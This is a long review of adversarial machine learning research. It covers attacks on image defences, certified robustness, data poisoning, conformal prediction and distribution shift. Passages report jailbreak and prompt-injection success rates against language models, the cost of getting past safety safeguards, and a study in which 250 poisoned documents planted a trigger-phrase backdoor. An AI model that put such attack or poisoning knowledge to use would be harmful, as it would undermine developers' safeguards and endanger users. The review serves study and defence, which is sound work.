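Researchers who proposed defences got better at testing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team attacked thirteen defences from the three main machine learning conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea, and published the results for every one chosen. The attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

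The table shows some of the defences that the 2018 and 2020 studies tested on CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8/255.

| Defence | Re-tested by | Robust accuracy first reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel value as a row of on/off switches | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
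| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | Tramèr and colleagues | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing them | Tramèr and colleagues | 35% | 15% |
| The same, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| A classifier checked by one detector per category | Tramèr and colleagues | 30% | 11% |
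| The detectors used alone as a classifier | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

All three defences that added a component to adversarial training did worse under attack than adversarial training alone. The added component had weakened the attacks used during training, so training never included the most damaging changes to the inputs.

The last two rows come from a defence that Tramèr and colleagues expected to survive. The original paper's adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once. Fooling one was enough, so the attack wasted much of its permitted change. The final 37% is well above zero, and the team stressed that they were judging the original tests, not dismissing the underlying ideas.

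These results may not generalise to other defences, because the attackers chose their targets and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies. His involvement is less of a concern because the teams released their attack code. The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

The bigger problem is that researchers chose which defences to attack, so the number that failed doesn't give a failure rate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences had failed under later analysis. The team searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that seemed to concern such defences. They selected 211 varied ones with public code but got only 46 to run, often because the others' software was out of date. Nobody knows how most of the other defences would fare under attack.

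Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack suite on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by over ten points (Talluri, 2026). *AUTO-ART*, Talluri's review of evaluation methods, also describes a 2025 study of defences that clean images with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The robustness of these defences collapsed once the attackers computed the gradient correctly. Researchers were still making the error that the paper on obfuscated gradients had described seven years earlier.

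Attacks that need less human work might help. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best AI agent broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations without human help. The ICML 2025 version reported 37% for several agents together. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that a coding agent has since devised attack algorithms that outperform all the existing ones in tests on language models. The 2020 claim no longer holds in general, although most of the real image defences withstood the 2025 agents.

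### From images to language models

Language models brought two new security problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new rates were above 90% for most of the defences. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario. An earlier study got past each of eight prompt injection defences more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

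Many developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, a practice that image researchers had largely given up by 2020. Nasr and colleagues judged this aspect of testing to be worse than it had been in image research a decade earlier. They attacked each defence in isolation, with ample computing power and on differing benchmarks, so the rates they reported can't be used to rank the defences or to predict how a product that combines several would perform.

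### The case that the field is not progressing

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that poor habits are only part of the trouble, and that the problems themselves have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper first circulated in 2025 and was published at ICML 2026.

Success is harder to define for an attack meant to elicit "harmful" text than for one meant to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without the relevant expertise struggle to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would be of any use. Attackers also face fewer limits. A developer who wants a model never to give certain information has to consider every possible input, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much each pixel of an image can change. In some studies the attacker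 may even retrain the model.

These changes make solutions harder to find. Adversarial training works on images because a program can find nearly the worst permitted change with little computation. Text consists of separate symbols that can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks, and skilled people often do better than programs. Developers therefore end up training against attacks they already know. Proofs are also impossible without a precise statement of what the attacker may do and what the model must not do.

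It is also hard to measure how well these defences work. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. A defence that filters answers in much the same way may score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judging model also fails to detect. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so testers also have to measure usefulness across a wide range of tasks. Companies change their models without notice, which can make earlier results impossible to repeat.

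Machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned, illustrates the shift. It originally meant producing a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular example, and exact solutions to that problem exist. With language models it has come to mean removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, although nobody can say precisely where the boundary between them lies.

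The argument fits prompt injection less well than some other problems. Rando and colleagues concede that success there is often clear, since one can check whether the model sent the unauthorised email. Their title also claims more than their evidence supports, because researchers who cannot measure progress reliably cannot easily establish that there has been none.

### Three replies

*Position* records several objections, including that the difficulty is a good sign because researchers have left a toy problem for the real one. On this view, small pixel changes were always a stand-in, and the field could have invented similar limits for text but chose not to. The *AutoAdvExBench* results give some support to this distrust of toy problems, since an agent broke 75% of the simplified, exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. Testers have also measured security without formally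 defining every attack, by recording how many hours or dollars a break takes. But a realistic problem does not guarantee realistic tests, as the twelve defences showed. Rando and colleagues answer that studies of real dangers are worthwhile, but that scientific understanding still needs narrow problems with clear rules.

Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute timed how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The government reported in December 2025 that the time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The institute's Xander Davies gave what appears to be the same comparison as 10 minutes against 7 hours, for models released six months apart (Davies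 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Davies called time a rough metric, but a 40-fold change is unlikely to be noise.

The testers nevertheless broke every system they tried, and the gains were uneven. Safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to break, while those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, and Davies credits engineering effort instead. A public contest reported in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* also found little connection between capability and security. Attacks in the contest succeeded between 1.5% and 6.7% of the time, depending on the model.

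Low rates like these can mislead. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% for single messages to 11.16% over longer conversations, and against GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but one would expect longer conversations to raise the rate. Rando and colleagues accept that the average attack may now fail more often, but they say the worst case has barely improved. That claim is too strong if a skilled team now needs hours where it once needed minutes.

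A single defence may not have to be perfect, because companies can surround a model with filters and monitoring, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a test of four leading models under identical conditions, measuring the cost of obtaining reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while getting past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

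Two models withstood the attacks, which supports the idea that safeguards can be good enough, at least for the most dangerous subjects and against that level of effort. This protects the public less than it protects the two companies, because an attacker can go to whichever capable model is weakest. Models that anyone can download are weaker still, about 15 times easier to break in Davies's comparison. Rando and colleagues worry about secrecy, because outsiders who cannot examine the layers separately cannot tell which one stopped the attacks or whether it will survive an attack aimed at it.

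### Whether computing power favours the attacker

Attackers and defenders can both use more computing power, so it matters who gains more from it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), a FAR.AI study first released in 2024. They turned language models into classifiers, for spam and other tasks, so that it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. One family of models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

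Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. In one case on the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model more than 50 times larger. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust, and on several tasks five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

For each model size, the team then compared D, the computation used for adversarial training, with A, the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes the points lay roughly along a line of slope *s*, so A grows in proportion to D^*s*. At a slope of 1, doubling D would double A. Every measured slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than they needed for a 2% success rate.

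Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Comparing only how fast each side's compute must grow may also make the defender's position look worse than it is, because the developer trains the model once while the attacker must spend compute on each input.

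However, the slopes were less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as real attacks usually do. The study covers mostly classifiers and tests only one defence, in a version that uses more computation than some alternatives. Generating the training attacks with less computation might be enough to change whether the attacker or the defender gains.

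## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

Proofs could end the cycle of published defences and repeat attacks, because once someone proves that no permitted change can fool a model on a given input, no later attacker can undo the result. Guarantees of this kind were requested in the first call, and researchers had begun to supply them before the end of 2016. Each guarantee depends on conditions, and most disagreement about these results is over whether those conditions hold in practice.

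### Certificates from random noise

Exact methods for proving robustness consider every permitted change to an input. None had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 activations when *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a guarantee for networks of any size.

Randomised smoothing starts from an existing classifier. A program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The program classifies all the copies and answers with the most common category. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this category, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

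R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of the copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the CIFAR-10 test described earlier limits each colour value separately. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of only up to about 5/255 per value, less than the 8/255 the test allows.

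When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies around it shifts too. The proof uses the overlap between the old and new clouds to limit how far the share of copies labelled "cat" can fall. The share falls most when the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. For the cat above, a change of size 1 could then lower the share from 99% to 63%, and a change of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, where the answer may flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

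The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier, but it needs p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Researchers estimate it from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and set the accepted risk at 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the standard calculation gives a lower bound of only 99.93% for p_A. With σ at 0.5, this limits the radius to 1.60, which is less than 1.74.

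More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius above a chosen size. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
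| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values. If a change is spread evenly over all of them, a radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by a third of one brightness step out of 255. Concentrated changes can be larger. For example, a radius of 1.0 allows 100 pixels to change by 25 steps each.

Newer versions of randomized smoothing clean each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, so developers can use large classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. The cleaned copies still differ slightly from photographs, which is a distribution shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) significantly improved the certificates by making the classifier robust to this shift. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaced much of the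 sampling with a formula, which made certification nearly ten times as fast and raised certified accuracy.

The main alternative builds the guarantee into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks whose layers limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. For example, if no category's score can change by more than the distance the image moves, and the top score leads by 1, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.5 to change the answer. Computing this bound takes one run of the network instead of thousands.

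*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled such networks up to a billion parameters and beat earlier ones on almost every measure. The exception was the largest radius tested on CIFAR-10, 108/255 or about 0.42, where a 2022 network had a higher certified accuracy of 49.0%. With extra synthetic images, at least one earlier design has reached 53.3%. A change of this size, spread evenly over an image, alters each value by about 2/255. The best robust accuracy measured with attacks is 73.71% under a per-value limit four times as large, so models seem to withstand much larger changes than anyone can prove they do.

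Researchers have also tried smoothing outside image classification, on systems that detect network intrusions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 59% to 82% across four tests. Attacks prepared on a different model failed on 91% to 100% of the samples that the system had classified correctly. These results differ partly because certificates are conservative by design, but the percentages are also based on different samples, and stronger attacks might have succeeded more often.

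### Whether a certificate provides security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users may expect too much of the word "certified". A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same near the input the system received. The answer may still be wrong, and someone may already have tampered with the input. Suppose an attacker moves the cat image by 3, well beyond its radius, until the classifier confidently answers "dog". The altered image can then receive its own certificate for the wrong answer. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything receives a certificate for every input. Researchers can discount such cases because they know the true labels, but a company that screens uploaded images does not know them.

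Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues advise developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access. A certificate for small changes in pixel values is unlikely to cover a rotated image. Cullen and colleagues judged that research on certification was still far from ready for deployment.

The theorem still holds. If the original cat image has a radius of 1.16 and the attacker can move it by at most 1, the answer remains "cat". Certified accuracy is therefore a valid lower limit on accuracy against an attacker who stays within the bound, as long as the images in use resemble the test images. That condition excludes distribution shift, the workshops' other main concern. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they worry that people will mistake it for a complete one and neglect other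 protections.

### Averages that survive corrupted data

Smoothing protects a trained model from altered inputs, but not from an attacker who corrupts its training data. In April 2016, two teams published solutions to a basic version of this problem, finding the average of many data points when an adversary has corrupted some of them.

Suppose each point has *d* coordinates, and each coordinate varies around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary inspects the points and replaces 1% of them. The adversary can move the ordinary average any distance by placing a single false point far enough away.

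The median is much safer in one dimension, where it rises by only about 0.01 even if all the false points lie on the high side. But the adversary can shift the median in every coordinate at once, and the combined error is about 0.01 × √*d*. With 10,000 coordinates, that is about 1, a hundred times the error in a single coordinate. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives the general figure as ε√*d*, where ε is the corrupted share.

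Removing obvious outliers doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 coordinates, a genuine point typically lies about 100 from the mean, because many small deviations add up. The adversary can place the false points at the same distance, all in one direction, and again move the average by 1, which is 1% of 100.

No single false point looks unusual, but together the false points raise the variance along the direction they share from 1 to about 100. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore have a program find the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance there is close to 1, the false points cannot have moved the average far, and the program returns the average. Otherwise, the program discards points that lie far out in that direction, where genuine points are rare, and repeats the check. The error is roughly proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number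 of coordinates.

Statisticians already had robust estimators for many dimensions, such as the Tukey median, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The new method runs in polynomial time, assuming the uncorrupted data follows a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016), Lai, Rao and Vempala assumed only a limit on how often extreme values occur, and their estimator's error was close to the best possible.

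When the variances and correlations are also unknown, the number of data points the method needs grows with *d*²/*ε*². With *d* = 3,072 colour values and *ε* = 1% corruption, this comes to nearly 100 billion points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Poisoned classifiers and language models

Classifiers are harder to protect than averages. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who discards outliers and then trains a simple linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the whole procedure and may add a fixed proportion of false examples. The team wanted an upper limit on the damage from any such attack, known or unknown.

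With enough data, the classifier's loss on new examples is close to its loss on the honest training examples. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the honest examples can't exceed the combined loss on honest and false examples. To find an upper bound on the combined loss, a program searches for the worst examples that the outlier filter would let through, alternating between choosing the most damaging example and adjusting the classifier. The search also produces an actual attack, so researchers can compare the bound with damage that an attacker could do. The argument assumes that there is enough data and that the filter doesn't discard honest examples the classifier depends on.

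When false examples equalled 30% of the honest data, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks tested pushed either error above 4%. Film reviews were much more vulnerable, and adding only 3% of false examples raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain many irrelevant words, which give an attacker more ways to get past the filter.

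In those tests the filter used the true centre of each category, which no real defender has. When it estimated the centres from corrupted data instead, 30% false examples raised the error on 1s and 7s to 40%. The next year the same three researchers published *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

Another method makes no assumption about the honest data. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each part and chooses the answer with the most votes from the models. Each altered example belongs to one part, so it can change at most one vote. An answer that leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes therefore stays the same after any *k* alterations. If 70 of 100 models vote "cat" and 20 vote "dog", an attacker who alters up to 24 examples cannot change the result.

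Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models. Many changes to a text are harmless, such as a reworded greeting from a payment assistant. They therefore certify not only that an answer stays the same, but also that a particular harmful answer, such as one naming a different recipient, cannot appear. Their certificates for an AI agent's use of software tools hold even if an attacker alters up to 0.5% of the data. In tests with real attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But every answer requires running many models, and they have not solved the resulting delay. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes both robust estimation and data splitting among training-time defences.

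Experiments on language models have also shown that an attacker needs little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a hidden response known as a backdoor. 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, and in a related experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

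Guarantees from robust statistics limit a model's average error according to the share of the data an attacker controls. They offer little protection against backdoors, even when that share is as small as 0.00016%, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally on almost every input and its average error hardly changes. Voting among separately trained models protects individual answers, but to withstand 250 altered documents, the winning answer must lead by 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Few developers could afford to train that many large language models from scratch, and each model would learn from only a small fraction of the text.

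Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more harmful. In experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), some poisoned examples had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The effect was strongest at intermediate proportions. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples associates the unwanted behaviour with the whole task, while clean examples without the trigger teach it to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

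### Estimating errors without labels

Nobody labels most of the inputs a system receives once it is in use, so its operators cannot count its mistakes. Without further assumptions, they cannot estimate the number either. For example, two hospitals could send identical scans to the same classifier, which could be right about every scan from one hospital and wrong about every scan from the other. Any method that uses only the scans must give both hospitals the same estimated error rate, and an estimate of 50% would be wrong by 50 percentage points for each.

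Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, looked for a weak assumption that would make the estimate possible. They allowed both the inputs and the correct label for a given input to differ from those in training, and assumed only that the input divides into three parts that are independent given the true label.

A simplified case shows why this is enough. Suppose a separate classifier looks at each part and answers yes or no, and each is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. Let *c* be a classifier's accuracy minus its error rate, so that 90% accuracy gives *c* = 0.8. If two classifiers make independent mistakes, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate equals *c*₁*c*₂.

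Suppose the three pairs of classifiers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of inputs. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two, so all three accuracies can be found without any labels. With only two classifiers, there would be one equation for two unknown accuracies.

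The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case all three classifiers are usually wrong. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" would produce the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang's method cannot detect this swap, so they report the lowest error over all ways of matching the predictions to the labels. The full method handles more than two categories and losses that take confidence into account. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of categories but not with the size of the input.

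The calculation can be badly wrong when the independence assumption fails. Suppose two of the classifiers are each 80% accurate but always make the same mistakes, perhaps because poor lighting affects both parts of an image. They agree every time, so the calculation gives both an accuracy of 100%. Steinhardt and Liang's method can account for a shared cause only if it is known and added to the model. The hospital example still applies to every later method, so anyone who reports accuracy without labels must assume something about how the data has changed.

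### Prediction sets with a fixed error rate

Conformal prediction fixes the error rate in advance instead of estimating it. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right one in, for example, 90% of cases, so an uncertain system has to return larger sets.

In the simplest version, a developer sets aside 999 labelled examples that the model has not seen and scores how badly the model did on each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the system outputs the set of labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold. If the new example is drawn in the same way as the other 999, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900 places, so the set contains the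 true label at least that often.

The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The argument holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces prediction sets too large to be useful.

Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators developed conformal prediction in the early 2000s. In December 2015, less than four months before the first call, Vovk (2015) listed the method's open problems in *Open Problems/Emerging Directions in Conformal Prediction*. He had proved the guarantee for the version above when the same set of examples is used for a whole batch of predictions, but other versions still lacked a proof. He also asked how much the method loses compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution. Other items concerned fair measures for competitions, unbalanced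 and very large datasets, and good software. None dealt with data that changes after training, which later became a major research topic.

The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, and coverage may be much lower for a particular group. Suppose 10% of the recordings used to set a speech recogniser's threshold contain accented speech. The prediction sets might contain the right transcription for 95% of the other recordings but only 45% of the accented ones, which averages 90%. If accented speech then rises to half of all recordings, coverage falls to 70%.

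In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed fixing this by reweighting the examples that set the threshold, as statisticians already did with training data. Each accented recording counts five times and each of the others about 0.56 times. The threshold rises, the prediction sets grow, and average coverage returns to 90%.

The repair has the same limits as ordinary reweighting. *JAWS* (2022) sets out these limits for prediction sets. The repair therefore cannot handle the zero overlap or the "shifts in the underlying prediction function" in Steinhardt's first call. A developer must also know, or estimate well, how much more common each kind of input has become, which is difficult when each input contains thousands of values.

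Later work relaxed some of these conditions. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues used fixed weights, which can favour recent examples, and bounded the loss of coverage when the data departs from exchangeability in unknown ways. The guarantee weakens as the data changes more. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) reviews work by other researchers who found weights for systems whose training data influences the inputs they receive next. This work answers part of the first call's question about data that depends on the system's own behaviour.

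Researchers have also combined prediction sets with protection against altered inputs. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), a version based on smoothing with 64 noisy copies of each image returned all ten categories for every CIFAR-10 test image. The guarantee held because a set of all ten categories always contains the right answer, but such a set gives the user no information.

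### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be learned

If the original data contains nothing like a new input, reweighting cannot help, and the system should instead recognise the input as unfamiliar. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, asks whether an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training data grows, some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector, at a single guaranteed rate for every situation in a given family.

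"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the algorithm must handle every possible distribution. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike, as two species of insect might in a blurred photograph. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%, and one that rejects everything has an error rate of 90%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The right choice therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. No algorithm can learn this from the training data, however large the dataset, because it contains no unfamiliar inputs.

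Even without the overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available detectors have limited complexity, can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps between examples, and a detector has to treat some of these gaps as familiar even though unfamiliar inputs may lie in them.

Fang and colleagues found that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, out-of-distribution detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result offers little reassurance for datasets of realistic size.

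Some cases are favourable under the theory, such as images that clearly differ from the training data in both subject and style. A leaf in Dietterich's net of stream insects might qualify, but a 55th kind of insect probably would not. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits in a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, for detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they seem, without a cut-off for rejection. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work in every setting.

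Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a detector to learn at the same rate in every situation. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) allows the rate to vary, which makes several of the impossible cases possible. A developer could then be sure that enough familiar data would eventually produce a good detector. But the amount needed may depend on unfamiliar inputs the developer has not yet seen, so the developer may have no way to tell when to stop collecting.

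## Accuracy on shifted data, and how much of the gain came from larger models

Every guarantee about new data rests on an assumption about how the data has changed, and developers seldom know whether the assumption holds. From 2019 onwards, several groups measured the drop in accuracy directly by building test sets that differed from the training data and running many existing models on them. They wanted to know whether any training method reduced the drop, or whether scores on these test sets rose only because models were becoming more accurate in general.

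### Damaged photographs

Dietterich, whose insect classifier mistook leaves for insects, helped build what became the standard test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the same kinds of damage, because the test would then no longer measure how well a model handles damage it hasn't seen before.

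A model's score on one kind of damage is the sum of its error rates at the five strengths, expressed as a percentage of the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The overall score is the average across all 15 kinds, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7, meaning it made about 23% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged photographs it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

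A second score counts only the mistakes that the damage adds. Suppose one model's error rate rises from 40% to 80% and another's from 20% to 60%. The second model is better on damaged photographs, but the damage adds 40 percentage points to both error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this score barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to repeat exactly the procedure that had produced the original ImageNet test set. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then selected 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. They also made a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images.

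Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The team equated the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. The results also don't fit the explanation that developers had spent a decade keeping whatever worked on the old test images. That should have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but the ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original scores.

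The extra difficulty affects people much less. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

### Hospitals, regions and cameras

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered shifts that arise in real applications. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran large numbers of models on three of them:

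| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer that has spread, in images of tissue samples | Several hospitals | A hospital absent from training |
| Classifying satellite images | 2002 to 2013 | 2016 to 2018, scored on the region with the lowest accuracy |
| Naming the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera | Some camera locations | Cameras in other locations |

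The most worrying result came from the tissue images. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. The spread remained after each model's scores were averaged over ten training runs, so a developer who saw only the scores from the familiar hospitals could not have told the good models from the useless ones. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread considerably.

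### Specialised methods under equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for coping with such changes. Most use data from several sources, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. The aim is to find patterns that hold in every domain and so might also hold in a new one. Each team had tested its own method with its own settings, much as the inventors of adversarial defences had done.

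*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. The researchers' software, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. It hides one domain at a time for testing and trains on the rest. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

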